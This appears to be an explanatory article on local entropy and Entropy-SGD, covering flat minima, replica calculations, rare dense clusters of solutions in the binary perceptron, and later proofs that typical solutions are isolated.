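# Entropy-SGD and local entropy: training neural networks toward wide valleys of the loss

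## Loss landscapes, flat minima and counting solutions

Local entropy scores a setting of a neural network's weights by how good that setting is and how many good settings lie nearby. Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues introduced it in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (2015) to explain why simple algorithms solve a learning problem that physicists had expected to be very hard. Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues used it in *Entropy-SGD* (2016) to build a training algorithm for deep networks. The hunch behind that algorithm, that wide valleys make for better networks than narrow ones, goes back to the 1990s. The mathematics comes from statistical physics and consists mostly of counting.

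### Weights, loss and valleys

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by way of a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights w. Training means choosing w. To compare one choice with another, practitioners score the network's error on each of M training examples and take the average, which they call the loss:

L(w) = (1/M) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(w)

Here ℓᵢ(w) is the error score on example i. The standard way to lower the loss is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the algorithm picks a small random batch of examples, typically 32 to 512, computes the slope of the loss on that batch, and moves the weights a short way downhill. Each batch is a different sample, so each step follows a noisy estimate of the slope of the full loss.

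The goal of training is low test error, meaning few mistakes on examples that the network did not train on. A network generalises well when its training error and test error are both low, but test error can be high even when training error is low. In one experiment in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016), a network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes got 99.1% of its training images right and 63.1% of its test images.

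Researchers often picture the loss as a landscape, where each setting of the weights is a point and the loss is the height there. Training moves downhill and ends near a minimum, the bottom of a valley. A minimum is flat, or wide, if the loss stays low for some distance around it, and sharp if the loss rises steeply within a small step. The usual local measure of flatness is curvature, the rate at which the slope changes with distance from the bottom.

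A real network has thousands or billions of directions to move in. Chaudhari and colleagues measured the curvature at a minimum of a small digit-reading network with about 47,000 weights. It was almost zero along about 94% of directions and nearly 40 along the steepest. So even an ordinary minimum is flat in most directions, and comparisons of sharpness are largely about the few steep ones. Huang and Deng's review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), describes evidence that curved paths of low loss join the solutions that different training runs reach, which makes the landscape of a large network look more like connected valleys than separate bowls.

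### Why a wide valley might generalise better

The oldest argument for preferring flat minima is based on description length. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, a conference paper that preceded their better-known 1997 journal article, defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which every point has similarly small error. Weights at a flat minimum can therefore be specified less precisely than weights at a sharp one without greatly increasing the error, and less precision takes fewer bits. For a weight between −1 and 1, specifying its value to within ±1/4 means naming one of four intervals, which takes 2 bits, while specifying it to within ±1/1024 takes 10. The minimum description length principle holds that, among models that fit the data, those with shorter descriptions tend to generalise better, roughly because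 they have less room to memorise noise.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber turned this into an algorithm. They imagined a box around each acceptable setting of the weights, with one edge per weight, inside which the error stays tolerable. The larger the box, the fewer bits are needed to describe the weights, and their method minimised the training error plus a multiple of that bit count. In one test, on a two-dimensional problem with 200 noisy training points, ordinary training had a test error 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above that of the best possible classifier over ten runs. Their method came within 0.25 points in every run. The networks were tiny, so the result is weak evidence about modern ones, but later work uses the same form of objective, which adds a term rewarding width to the loss.

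A more geometric argument starts from the fact that training data are only a sample, so the test loss is a slightly different landscape. We can picture it as the training landscape moved sideways by a small shift Δ. Weights at the bottom of the training valley then sit a little way up the wall of the test valley. Because the slope at the bottom is zero, the extra loss depends on the curvature. *ZENITH* (2026), a paper on optimisation methods, puts this extra loss at no more than about ½λ‖Δ‖², where λ is the largest curvature in any direction. For a shift of 0.1, the extra loss is at most 0.005 when λ is 1 and at most 0.5 when λ is 100.

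*Asymmetric Valleys* (He, Huang and Yuan, 2019) provides decent support for the assumption that the test loss landscape is a shifted copy of the training landscape. He and colleagues moved the weights of a trained 110-layer image network along a straight line and plotted the training and test loss. After they aligned the two curves' minimum heights, the largest gap between the curves was 0.223. Shifting one curve sideways by 0.4 reduced that gap to 0.034. Results were similar for other lines, networks and datasets. However, a shift that works along one line need not be part of a single shift that works for the whole landscape. They also found that many valleys were steep on one side and gentle on the other, which a single measure of width doesn't capture.

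The idea became widely known in 2016 through experiments by Keskar and colleagues. They trained six networks twice, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of a tenth of the training set. Training accuracy was high in both cases, but all six networks did worse on test data after large-batch training, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. They then measured sharpness by searching for the highest loss in a small box around each solution. For the 100-class network above, the sharpness score was about 13 after small-batch training and 422 after large-batch training. They argued that the noise in small batches shakes the weights out of sharp valleys, whereas the slope computed from a large batch is too steady to do this.

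This correlation is looser than people often remember. When Keskar and colleagues trained on randomly altered copies of the images, the large-batch version of that same network beat the small-batch one, 65.9% to 63.1%, even though its minimum was still sharp. The accuracy gap also turned out to be avoidable. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) set out to close it, and the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that the gap came from making too few weight updates. With suitable learning rates, training on the large ImageNet collection lost no accuracy at batches of up to 8,192 images. The finding matters mostly for its historical role in making flatness a respectable goal. Whether flatness predicts generalisation at all is still disputed.

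### Weighing depth against number

On either argument, a good place in the landscape has low loss and plenty of room around it. Anyone who wants to search for such places needs an exchange rate between the two, and statistical physics has one ready. Physicists describe a system by its possible configurations and the energy of each. Here a configuration is a setting of the weights and its energy is the loss. The Gibbs distribution (also called the Boltzmann distribution) gives each configuration the probability

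P(w) = exp(−βL(w)) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(−βL(w)) over all configurations.

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the distribution favors low loss. At β = 0, every configuration is equally likely. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the configurations with the lowest loss. The partition function Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it is also useful as a weighted count of all configurations, in which those with lower loss get more weight.

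Suppose a system has one configuration with loss 0 and 1,000 configurations with loss 1. At β = 1, the perfect configuration has weight 1 and each of the others has weight e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. The others together weigh about 368, so Z ≈ 369, and a random draw picks the perfect configuration only 0.3% of the time. At β = 10, each of the others weighs 0.000045 and together they weigh 0.045, so a random draw picks the perfect configuration 96% of the time.

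The entropy of a group of equally likely configurations is the logarithm of their number, so it is 0 for the single perfect configuration and log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 for the 1,000 others. (All logarithms here are natural.) The total weight of a group is then exp(entropy − β × loss), so a larger number of configurations can offset a higher loss. The 1,000 configurations together outweigh the perfect one as long as 6.9 − β is positive, that is, up to β ≈ 6.9.

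The entropy of a whole distribution is log Z plus β times the average loss, a formula Scardecchia (2025) derives in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*. The entropy is 6.9 at β = 1 and 0.48 at β = 10, equivalent to about 1,000 and 1.6 equally likely configurations. These counts are a reasonable summary of how many configurations have substantial probability at each temperature.

If the thousand configurations form the floor of a wide valley and the one lies at the bottom of a narrow shaft, this is the trade-off that flat-minimum methods aim for. But the Gibbs distribution ignores location, so the thousand configurations have the same total weight whether they are side by side or scattered across the landscape. Local entropy takes location into account by computing the logarithm of Z over the neighbourhood of one chosen point.

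### The perceptron and its solutions

Physicists first worked out the case of the perceptron, a network with a single layer. It takes a pattern ξ of N numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and outputs the sign of the sum, +1 or −1. In the binary perceptron, every weight is +1 or −1, so there are 2ᴺ possible settings of the weights. A solution is a setting that gives the correct label for every pattern in a given list. In the storage version of the problem, the labels are random, with +1 and −1 equally likely, so there is no rule to learn and the only question is how many patterns the perceptron can fit. In the teacher-student version, another perceptron supplies the labels, and one can also ask how well a solution labels new patterns.

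In a small example, five weights, each +1 or −1, must give two patterns the label +1. With w = (+1, −1, +1, +1, −1) and the first pattern (+1, +1, −1, +1, −1), the products are +1, −1, −1, +1 and +1. Their sum is +1, so the label is correct. The second pattern, (−1, −1, −1, +1, −1), also gives a sum of +1, so w is a solution. The number of patterns per weight is α = 2/5 = 0.4, and ten of the 32 possible weight settings are solutions.

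The loss has no slope or curvature when weights are binary, so the counterpart of a wide valley is a solution with many other solutions at small Hamming distance. The Hamming distance between two settings of the weights is the number of positions in which they differ, and dividing it by the number of weights N gives a normalised distance d between 0 and 1. Many papers instead use the overlap q, the average product of corresponding weights, which equals 1 − 2d.

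The small example contains both kinds. Flipping the third weight of w makes both sums +3. Flipping any single weight changes a sum by 2, so all five settings at distance 1 from this new solution are also solutions. The original w has only one neighbouring solution. Of the ten solutions, six have one neighbouring solution, two have two, and two have five, so a solution picked at random will most likely have only one.

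In large systems, the most likely outcome becomes nearly certain. *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* (Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues, 2023) calls a solution typical if it comes from a uniform draw over all solutions. Atypical solutions are those whose chance of turning up in such a draw goes to zero as N grows. They can still be very numerous. If there were e³⁰⁰ solutions in all and e²⁰⁰ of a special kind, there would be too many special ones to list, yet a random draw would hit one only about once in 10⁴³ tries.

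In the binary perceptron with random labels, typical solutions are isolated, meaning that reaching the nearest other solution requires flipping a number of weights proportional to the total. Searching for these isolated solutions one flip at a time ought to be hopeless. Simple algorithms still succeed because they end up in rare, dense clusters of solutions that sampling solutions uniformly would almost never find.

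### What the replica method computes

Claims about typical solutions rest largely on the replica method, a calculation from the physics of disordered materials. It addresses the problem that the number of solutions, Z, depends on which random patterns are drawn. (Z is the partition function, which equals the number of solutions when only perfect settings count.) The goal is a figure that holds for nearly every draw, and the plain average of Z is a bad choice. Suppose 99 datasets out of 100 have 10 solutions and one has a million. The average is about 10,000, which is far from the count for any of the datasets. Averaging the logarithm of Z and converting back gives about 11, close to the count for nearly all of them.

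In the binary perceptron, the average number of solutions can be far larger than the typical number. Each random pattern rules out half of all weight settings on average, so with N weights and αN patterns the average number of solutions is 2ᴺ × 2^(−αN), which grows exponentially with N for every α below 1. Yet a typical dataset has no solutions once α exceeds the capacity, about 0.833. Between 0.833 and 1, the average comes entirely from rare datasets that still have solutions. Malatesta (2023) explains in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks* that the logarithm of the number of solutions behaves like a sum of many independent terms, so its average and its most probable value agree when N is large.

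Averaging a logarithm directly is usually too hard. The replica method goes around the problem with an identity:

⟨log Z⟩ = limit as n → 0 of (⟨Zⁿ⟩ − 1)/n

The angle brackets stand for an average over the random patterns. With Z = 10 and n = 0.001, the right-hand side is 2.305, close to log 10 = 2.303. When n is a whole number, Zⁿ counts the ways to choose n settings, called replicas, that all solve the same patterns, and physicists can average this count over the patterns. The result depends on the overlaps between replicas. They then assume a form for these overlaps, the simplest being that every pair has the same overlap, and continue the formula from whole numbers down to n = 0. This gives the entropy of the solutions and the overlap between two typical ones.

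This is not a rigorous proof. Values at whole numbers alone do not determine the values near zero, the calculation swaps the order of two limits without justification, and the form of the overlaps is a guess that one can test but not guarantee. Still, the replica method has a very good record. It predicted the capacity of 0.833 in 1989, and mathematicians later proved matching lower and upper bounds, but only if certain numerical conditions hold. Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, offers a computer-assisted proof of those conditions, which would complete the argument, though nobody had independently reproduced or peer reviewed it when it appeared in July 2026.

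## Rare dense clusters of solutions in the binary perceptron

Solutions exist below the capacity of 0.833, but whether they can be found depends on how they are arranged, and replica calculations gave a discouraging result. Huang and Kabashima (2014), in *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses*, picked a reference solution uniformly at random and calculated how many other solutions lie at each distance from it. Far from the reference, the number is exponentially large in N. It falls as the distance shrinks, and below a certain distance there are no other solutions. This minimum distance is a fixed fraction of the weights, which is positive for every α above zero and grows with α. If it is 1%, reaching the nearest other solution takes 100 flips when N is 10,000 and 10,000 flips when N is a million.

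*Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026) proves that typical solutions are isolated and gives a simple reason. Every weight enters the sum for every pattern, and some patterns are always close to the borderline. With 10,001 weights and α = 0.4, there are about 4,000 patterns. Their sums are typically around 100 in size, and roughly 60 of the patterns are correct by the smallest possible margin, with a sum of +1. Flipping one weight moves every sum up or down by 2, so about half of those 60 patterns become wrong. The chance that all 60 stay correct is about 1 in 10¹⁸.

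Huang and Kabashima concluded that this geometry makes the problem hard. An algorithm that changes a few weights at a time has to cross wide stretches of wrong settings, full of local minima where no small change reduces the number of errors. They expected learning at any fixed α to take time exponential in N. Simulated annealing, a standard search method, behaves this way. It flips one weight at a time, accepting many harmful flips at first and then fewer and fewer, and it gets stuck on the binary perceptron.

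### Four algorithms that work anyway

Yet by 2015, four algorithms could solve large instances in a time roughly proportional to N. For each algorithm, Baldassi and colleagues listed the largest α at which it still succeeds.

The most systematic of the four build on belief propagation, a method for estimating probabilities by passing messages between weights and patterns. The message from a pattern to a weight estimates how strongly that pattern favors +1 over −1 for that weight, given the current estimates for all the other weights. Each weight then sends each pattern a revised estimate that combines the messages from all the other patterns. Once the messages stop changing, they give the share of solutions in which each weight is +1, along with an estimate of the total number of solutions.

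These shares do not by themselves give a solution. In the five-weight example, the first weight is +1 in exactly half of the ten solutions that satisfy the two patterns, so its share does not indicate which value to choose. Reinforced belief propagation addresses this by pushing each weight in the direction it already leans, with a push that grows over the rounds until every weight has settled on +1 or −1. This method finds solutions up to α ≈ 0.74. Reinforced Max-Sum, a variant that uses related messages, reaches about 0.75.

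The other two, SBPI and CP+R, are much cruder. SBPI is a version of reinforced belief propagation without the parts that would be unrealistic in a brain. It takes patterns one at a time, gives each weight only a few internal states, and updates each weight using only locally available information. CP+R simplifies it further by replacing one of its rules with random reinforcement. Both still reach about 0.69, which was the most puzzling result, since neither has an obvious way to find a solution among so many possible weight configurations.

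### What lies around the solutions they find

One possible explanation is that the algorithms do not find typical solutions. Baldassi and colleagues tested this by exploring the space around solutions that SBPI found at α = 0.4.

Their first test was a random walk with N = 1,001 that started at a solution and moved only to neighboring settings that were also solutions. A walk that starts at a typical solution cannot take a step, but walks from SBPI's solutions reached distances proportional to N. The researchers also used the number of neighbors that were solutions along the way to estimate how many solutions lay at each distance. This number grew exponentially with N.

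The second test used belief propagation to count solutions, with N = 10,001. Adding a pull toward the reference solution makes nearby solutions count for more, and varying the strength of the pull gives the count at different distances. The counts per weight were higher than those from the walks, as expected, because a walk can only detect solutions connected to its start by a chain of single flips. Both were far above the prediction for a typical solution.

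A comparison in the teacher-student version of the problem makes it unlikely that a flaw in the counting method produced this result. The teacher is a known solution that no algorithm had to find. At α = 0.5, belief propagation around the teacher agreed with the calculation for typical solutions, which predicts isolation, but belief propagation around an SBPI solution did not.

### Reweighting solutions by their neighbors

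The existing theory could not describe such solutions because it gave every solution the same weight, and the isolated ones are overwhelmingly more numerous. Baldassi and colleagues changed the weights. For a reference solution w̃, let 𝒩(w̃, d) be the number of solutions at normalized Hamming distance d from it. They gave each reference solution the weight 𝒩(w̃, d)ʸ, where the power y sets how much neighbors count, and studied the sum of these weights through the quantity

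F(d, y) = −(1/Ny) log Σ 𝒩(w̃, d)ʸ, summed over all solutions w̃.

This is a free energy, which in physics means the logarithm of a partition function multiplied by a conventional factor. The energy here is minus the logarithm of the neighbor count, and y acts as the inverse temperature. The calculation is an example of large-deviation analysis, the study of events too rare to show up in an ordinary average.

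The five-weight example shows the effect of y at distance 1/5, which is a single flip. At y = 2, the six solutions with one neighbor weigh 1 each, the two with two neighbors weigh 4 each, and the two with five neighbors weigh 25 each, for a total of 64.

| y | Share of the six solutions with one neighbor | Share of the two with two neighbors | Share of the two with five neighbors | Average log of neighbor count | Equivalent number of equally likely solutions |
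|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.46 | 10 |
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 0.94 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 9% | 13% | 78% | 1.34 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% | 1.60 | 2.1 |

At y = 0, this is the ordinary uniform draw. As y increases, the draw concentrates on fewer and fewer reference solutions, favoring the best-connected ones.

The last two columns correspond to the two main quantities in the full calculation. The local entropy S_I(d, y) is the average of log 𝒩(w̃, d) over reference solutions drawn with the new weights, divided by N. The external entropy S_E(d, y) is the logarithm of the effective number of reference solutions under these weights, also divided by N. About exp(N·S_E) references dominate the sum, and each has about exp(N·S_I) solutions at distance d. Their total weight is therefore exp(N(S_E + y·S_I)), so −yF = S_E + y·S_I. Computing F for different values of y gives both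 entropies, since S_I is the slope of −yF as y changes and S_E is what remains after subtracting y·S_I from −yF.

In large systems the switch from one group to another is abrupt. Suppose there are e³⁰⁰ typical solutions, each with e¹⁰ other solutions at the chosen distance, and e²⁰⁰ special ones with e⁶⁰ each. The typical solutions have a total weight of e^(300 + 10y) and the special ones e^(200 + 60y), so the two groups have equal weight at y = 2. At y = 1.9 the special solutions have less than 1% of the weight, and at y = 2.1 they have more than 99%.

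### How far to turn up y

To find the densest surroundings, y should ideally be infinite, but the calculated external entropy turns negative once y is large enough, for every α and every d. A true external entropy cannot be negative, because it comes from the logarithm of a count of solutions, and that count cannot be smaller than one. With 1,000 weights, for example, an external entropy of −0.01 would mean e⁻¹⁰ reference solutions. One of the calculation's assumptions must therefore be wrong when y is large enough to make the external entropy negative.

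Baldassi and colleagues therefore set y, separately for each α and d, to the value y* at which the external entropy is zero, which is the largest value that still gives consistent results. At y*, the number of reference solutions no longer grows exponentially with N, although there is still more than one. Since a higher y would favor even denser surroundings, they think their local entropy values are probably slightly too low.

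Replica symmetry is the assumption that fails. To average log Σ 𝒩ʸ over the random patterns, the replica method uses n copies of the system. When y is a whole number, 𝒩(w̃, d)ʸ counts the ways to choose y solutions at distance d from w̃, so each copy contains a reference solution and y others around it, rather than the single solution in the plain count. All n(y + 1) settings of the weights must fit the same patterns. The method then extends the resulting formula to n = 0 and to values of y that are not whole numbers. These replicas are only a mathematical device, but the same construction later led to algorithms that train several real copies of a network at once.

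There are now several kinds of overlap, such as those between two reference solutions, between two solutions around the same reference, and between two solutions around different references. Replica symmetry is the assumption that all overlaps of the same kind are equal. It fails when solutions split into separate groups, because a single value cannot describe both the overlap between replicas in the same group and the overlap between replicas in different groups. Scardecchia describes the usual remedy, which is to allow a separate value for each case and, if necessary, repeat the subdivision within each group. Each step adds unknowns and nested integrals, and Baldassi and colleagues found a further step too computationally demanding for this version of the problem.

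Their calculation already separates solutions around the same reference from solutions around different ones, so it closely resembles a calculation with one step of symmetry breaking. They checked whether the standard one-step equations, which don't fix a distance to the reference, would also have revealed the dense regions, and found no trace of them. The dense regions appear only when the calculation specifies a distance from the reference, which helps explain how 25 years of replica calculations missed them.

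### Dense cores at every α below capacity

With random labels, the local entropy is positive at all sufficiently small distances for every α below 0.833, so the best reference solutions have exponentially many solutions close to them.

The regions are also about as dense as they could be. At α = 0 there are no patterns, so every setting of the weights is a solution. With 1,000 weights, that includes about 2.6 × 10²³ settings that differ from a given one in exactly 10 positions. Near d = 0, the local entropy curves for all values of α nearly coincide with the α = 0 curve, so almost every setting close to the center of a dense region appears to be a solution. This conclusion needs some caution because the curves show logarithms divided by N. A gap of 0.001 below the α = 0 curve would be invisible on a plot, but with 10,000 weights it would mean that only one setting in 22,000 is a solution.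 The dense region shrinks as α grows and disappears at capacity.

At large distances the local entropy becomes equal to the ordinary entropy of all solutions, because typical solutions far from any reference are so numerous that the dense region has no noticeable effect on the count.

The numerical tests fit this picture well. At α = 0.4, the belief-propagation counts around SBPI's solutions lie between the curve for typical solutions and the curve for the best references. They should fall below the latter because the reference is optimized separately at each distance in the theory but stays fixed in the test. Baldassi, Gerace and colleagues (2017), in *On the role of synaptic stochasticity in training low-precision neural networks*, later found the same kind of solution with a very different method, giving each weight a probability of being +1 and adjusting these probabilities by plain gradient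 descent. The probabilities drifted toward 0 or 1 during training, and rounding them gave solutions up to α ≈ 0.63. In their replica calculation, the rounded weights lay in a dense region once the probabilities were close enough to 0 or 1. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) extends the results to weights with several possible values, describing typical solutions as isolated and those found by algorithms as non-isolated.

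### The change near α = 0.77

Up to α ≈ 0.77, the local entropy increases steadily with distance until it meets the ordinary entropy. At α = 0.78, part of the curve slopes downward, and at 0.79 the curve has a gap and some of its values are negative.

The downward stretch is self-contradictory. At its edges, the solutions around a reference are exactly as close to one another as they are to the reference, so any of them could also serve as a reference. There are exponentially many of these solutions, but y* was chosen so that the number of references is not exponential. Replica symmetry therefore fails again, and adjusting y does not fix it.

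Baldassi and colleagues conjecture that below 0.77, the densest cores of solutions lie inside a huge connected structure that an algorithm can enter from far away and follow inward. Above 0.77, they suggest, this structure breaks up and the cores become isolated and hard to find.

This is a guess about geometry based on where an approximation stops working, so one could reasonably discount it. The best evidence for it is that Reinforced Max-Sum fails at about 0.75, just below the predicted break and well short of capacity. Stojnic (2025), in *Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons*, used a different mathematical method and found that the local entropy breaks down between 0.77 and 0.78. The best solvers now reach 0.75 to 0.77. Still, this agreement does not prove that efficient algorithms are impossible above 0.77.

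### Generalization in the teacher-student problem

With random labels, solutions in a dense region can be easier to find but cannot generalize better, because there is no rule to learn. In the teacher-student version, they might be easier to find and also generalize better. The teacher is always a solution there, and exponentially many others exist up to α = 1.245, above which the teacher is the only solution.

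A solution whose overlap with the teacher is q mislabels a new random pattern with probability arccos(q)/π. This error rate is 14% at q = 0.9 and 4.5% at q = 0.99.

In this version too, typical solutions are isolated and dense regions exist alongside them. The local entropy curves stop being well behaved at α ≈ 1.1, compared with 0.77 for random labels. The four algorithms also perform well outside a window of α from roughly 1 to 1.5. Reference solutions in dense regions generally have much lower error on new patterns than typical solutions. For references with dense surroundings at d = 0.025, the predicted error closely matches the measured error of solutions that SBPI found with 10,001 weights, averaged over 100 samples at each α. Selecting references by their neighbor count at larger distances lowers the error further, until the distance at which the local entropy merges with the ordinary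 entropy, after which the error stays flat.

In the 2017 paper, Baldassi and colleagues gave a loose but sensible argument for why solutions with many neighbors should predict better than isolated ones. With no information beyond the labeled patterns, the best possible prediction comes from averaging over all solutions. A solution in the middle of a dense region agrees with many others, so it roughly approximates that average.

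The teacher shows the limits of this argument, because it makes no errors on new patterns even though it is isolated and its surroundings look the same as those of any other typical solution. Local entropy identifies solutions that are likely to generalize well when the teacher is unknown, as it usually is in learning, but it does not measure how correct a solution is.

### A test on handwritten digits

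Random patterns are convenient for theory but unlike real data. As a first check on more realistic data, Baldassi and colleagues trained a network with binary weights on MNIST, a set of 70,000 grayscale images of handwritten digits, 10,000 of them reserved for testing.

They built the network from committee machines, small groups of perceptrons whose majority vote is the group's output. The groups' outputs feed into ten totals through fixed random weights of +1 or −1, and the largest total determines the digit. Gradient descent does not work directly on binary weights, so they extended CP+R instead. When the network labels an image wrongly, the method finds the groups that contributed to the mistake. Of the perceptrons that voted wrongly in each of these groups, it corrects the one whose sum is closest to changing sign.

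The smallest network that learned every training image had 30 groups of 11 perceptrons and made 2.4% errors on the test images. A network with 200 groups of 81, or about 8 million weights, made 1.25%. Test error did not get worse when training error reached zero or when the network grew, so there was no sign of overfitting. The improvement from 2.4% to 1.25% can't be attributed to size alone, because the larger network's training rule also made corrections when the right digit won by too small a margin, which may well have helped.

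A random walk through the solutions of the smallest network gave much the same result as in the perceptron. The trained solution belonged to a large connected cluster, and as the walk moved away from that solution, the density of solutions fell and the test error rose. This is what one would expect if density helps generalization, but it is fairly weak evidence. The walk drifts at random from a solution that a learning algorithm chose, so other useful properties of that solution could fade along with the density.

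### Local entropy as something to maximize

If the algorithms succeed because they end up in dense regions, it makes sense to search for such regions directly. Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues sketched an algorithm for this, Entropy-driven Monte Carlo, in the earlier paper and developed it in *Local entropy as a measure for sampling solutions in Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2015).

The reference can no longer be required to be a solution, because a search has to start from a configuration that isn't one. Without that requirement, the replica-symmetric calculation gives absurd results, including a positive local entropy above capacity, where there are no solutions. One step of symmetry breaking among the references, with y taken to infinity, removes most of these problems. The external entropy is still negative, but much less so, and it approaches zero at small distances. The local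 entropy curves have the same general form as before, with a change again at α ≈ 0.77. The most useful result is that the probability that the best reference mislabels any given pattern falls exponentially toward zero as the distance shrinks. Maximizing local entropy over a small enough neighborhood is therefore very likely to produce a solution, even though the reference isn't required to be one.

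The algorithm scores a reference setting w̃ by

(1/N) log Σ exp(γ w·w̃), summed over all solutions w,

where w·w̃ is the sum of the products of corresponding weights. This is a softer version of the count at a fixed distance. Every solution contributes, but each position in which it differs from w̃ multiplies its contribution by e^(−2γ). The scope γ thus determines how large a neighborhood matters. The search itself is simple:

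1. Start from a random setting w̃ and estimate its score with belief propagation.
2. Flip one weight of w̃ at random and estimate the score again.
3. Keep the flip if the score has gone up, and undo it otherwise.
4. If no flip helps and w̃ is not yet a solution, raise γ and continue.

Step 3 can also allow occasional harmful flips, with 1/y as the temperature, but Baldassi and colleagues found that this was often unnecessary. Raising γ, which they called scoping, mattered more. With a small γ, the search covers a wide area and moves toward the right region, and a larger γ then narrows it to a center within that region. In their scaling tests, they started γ at 0.42, where each differing weight multiplies a solution's contribution by 0.43, and raised it if necessary to 1.47, where the factor is 0.05.

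In the five-weight example, the setting (+1, +1, +1, +1, −1) gets the second pattern wrong. If each of the ten solutions adds 0.43^d to a setting's score, where d is the number of weights on which the two differ, this setting scores about 2.05. Flipping the second weight gives a solution with one neighbor and raises the score to 2.49. Flipping the third weight as well gives a solution with five neighbors and a score of 3.56. Both flips raise the score, so the search can choose them without counting errors.

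Baldassi and colleagues compared Entropy-driven Monte Carlo with simulated annealing on 100 random instances at each of several sizes, from 201 to 1,601 weights. At α = 0.3, annealing solved every instance, but its number of steps grew exponentially with the number of weights N, while that of Entropy-driven Monte Carlo grew as N^1.23. According to the fitted curves, an instance with 1,601 weights takes annealing about 7 billion steps and Entropy-driven Monte Carlo about 4,700. At α = 0.6, annealing failed on some instances with 201 weights and on every instance with 401. Entropy-driven Monte Carlo solved every instance at every size, with steps growing as N^1.74.

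Step counts make Entropy-driven Monte Carlo look faster than it is, because each of its steps requires a run of belief propagation, while a step of annealing only recounts the errors. Baldassi and colleagues acknowledge that it is much slower than reinforced belief propagation in running time. They expected it to reach a similar α, around 0.75, but did not test this. The method was therefore never a serious competitor as a perceptron solver, but it does show that the landscape of local entropy is far smoother than the landscape of errors. A search that accepts only improvements gets stuck almost immediately when it minimizes errors, even in small systems, but it reaches a solution when it maximizes local entropy.

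They also tried it on random K-satisfiability, where the task is to set many variables to true or false so that a list of conditions is satisfied. Each condition involves only K variables, whereas every pattern in the perceptron involves all the weights. With K = 4 and eight conditions per variable, a comparatively easy case, the number of steps grew as N^1.15 for N up to 10,000 variables. Above about 9.4 conditions per variable, the messages of belief propagation often fail to converge. Averaging them still gave a rough estimate of local entropy, which was evidently enough to guide the search, though it made the search slow. A faster version, which flips many variables at once in the directions given by the messages, solved instances close to the point where solutions cease to exist.

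## Later proofs and calculations on dense regions

In 2015, nobody had proved that almost all solutions of the binary perceptron are isolated, or that algorithms succeed by reaching rare dense regions instead. Mathematicians have since proved the first claim at every α. They have proved parts of the second, mostly at values of α well below those that algorithms reach in practice. Why algorithms fail as α approaches capacity is still unsettled.

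### A perceptron that is easier to count

Several of these proofs began with a variant, the symmetric binary perceptron. Its weights are still +1 or −1, but a setting now solves a pattern when the sum lies between −κ√N and +κ√N. The pattern entries are drawn from a normal distribution. At κ = 1, a random setting solves a random pattern 68% of the time. The variant is not a practical classifier, but mathematicians expect its solutions to be arranged much like those of the ordinary perceptron, as Sah and Sawhney (2023) note in *Distribution of the threshold for the symmetric perceptron*.

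Its advantage is that whenever w is a solution, −w is one too, which makes averages much more informative. At κ = 1 the average number of solutions is 2ᴺ × 0.683^(αN), which shrinks toward zero as N grows if α exceeds 1.815. Above that point almost no dataset has a solution, because a count that averages 0.001 can be 1 or more for at most one dataset in a thousand. This argument, called the first-moment method, gives an upper limit on the capacity. For the ordinary perceptron that limit is 1, well above the capacity of 0.833.

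For a lower limit, mathematicians use the second-moment method, which rests on the inequality

probability of at least one solution ≥ ⟨Z⟩² / ⟨Z²⟩,

where ⟨Z²⟩ is the average number of pairs of solutions. In the ordinary perceptron, with every label set to +1, all solutions lean toward the patterns and therefore toward one another. Datasets whose patterns happen to point in similar directions have far more solutions than usual, and they dominate the average number of pairs. At α = 0.4 with 1,000 weights, ⟨Z²⟩ is about 10¹² times ⟨Z⟩², so the inequality guarantees a solution with a probability of only about one in a trillion. In the symmetric version the solutions have no common lean, because each comes with its opposite, and the ratio stays bounded as N grows. The first-moment limit is then the true capacity. Sah and Sawhney even worked out how much it varies: the number of patterns at which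 solutions run out differs between datasets by only a constant amount, however large N is.

### Typical solutions are isolated

Perkins and Xu, and later Abbe, Li and Sly, proved that typical solutions of the symmetric version are isolated at every α below capacity. As Gong and Li explain, both proofs start from a planted dataset, which is made by picking a setting w at random and then drawing only patterns that w solves. It is fairly easy to show that w is isolated in a planted dataset, since the average number of other solutions near it goes to zero. But planting favors datasets with many solutions. A dataset with twice the average number is twice as likely to turn up as it would be without planting, and one with a millionth of the average number hardly ever does. The result therefore carries over to ordinary datasets only if their solution counts are not far below the average. Perkins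 and Xu established this by adding patterns one at a time and tracking the count. Abbe, Li and Sly found the full distribution of the ratio of the count to its average.

In the ordinary perceptron, researchers expect the typical number of solutions to be exponentially smaller than the average at every α, so neither route works. Gong and Li's proof, from October 2026, avoids the comparison. The fraction of solutions with a close neighbor depends on how often a solution w and a nearby setting w′ are both solutions, divided by the total number of solutions Z. The division by Z makes the problem hard. Each extra pattern that w solves can only make w′ less likely to be a solution too and Z smaller, which makes 1/Z larger. Since the probability that w′ is a solution and 1/Z move in opposite directions, the average of their product is at most the product of their averages. This step uses the FKG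 inequality, which requires independent random variables. Gong and Li obtained these by letting the number of patterns be random instead of fixed.

The remaining quantity, the probability that a single pattern separates w from w′, is easy to estimate. With a million weights and α = 0.4, there are about e¹⁰¹⁸ settings exactly 100 flips from w, but each contributes at most about e⁻¹²⁷³, so together they contribute almost nothing.

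The theorem holds at every α above zero. With near certainty, all but a fraction e^(−c√N) of the solutions have no other solution within δN flips, where c and δ are positive constants that depend on α. The same argument shows that solutions with exponentially many others within δN flips make up an exponentially small share of all solutions. This agrees with the 2015 prediction that dense regions are exponentially rare.

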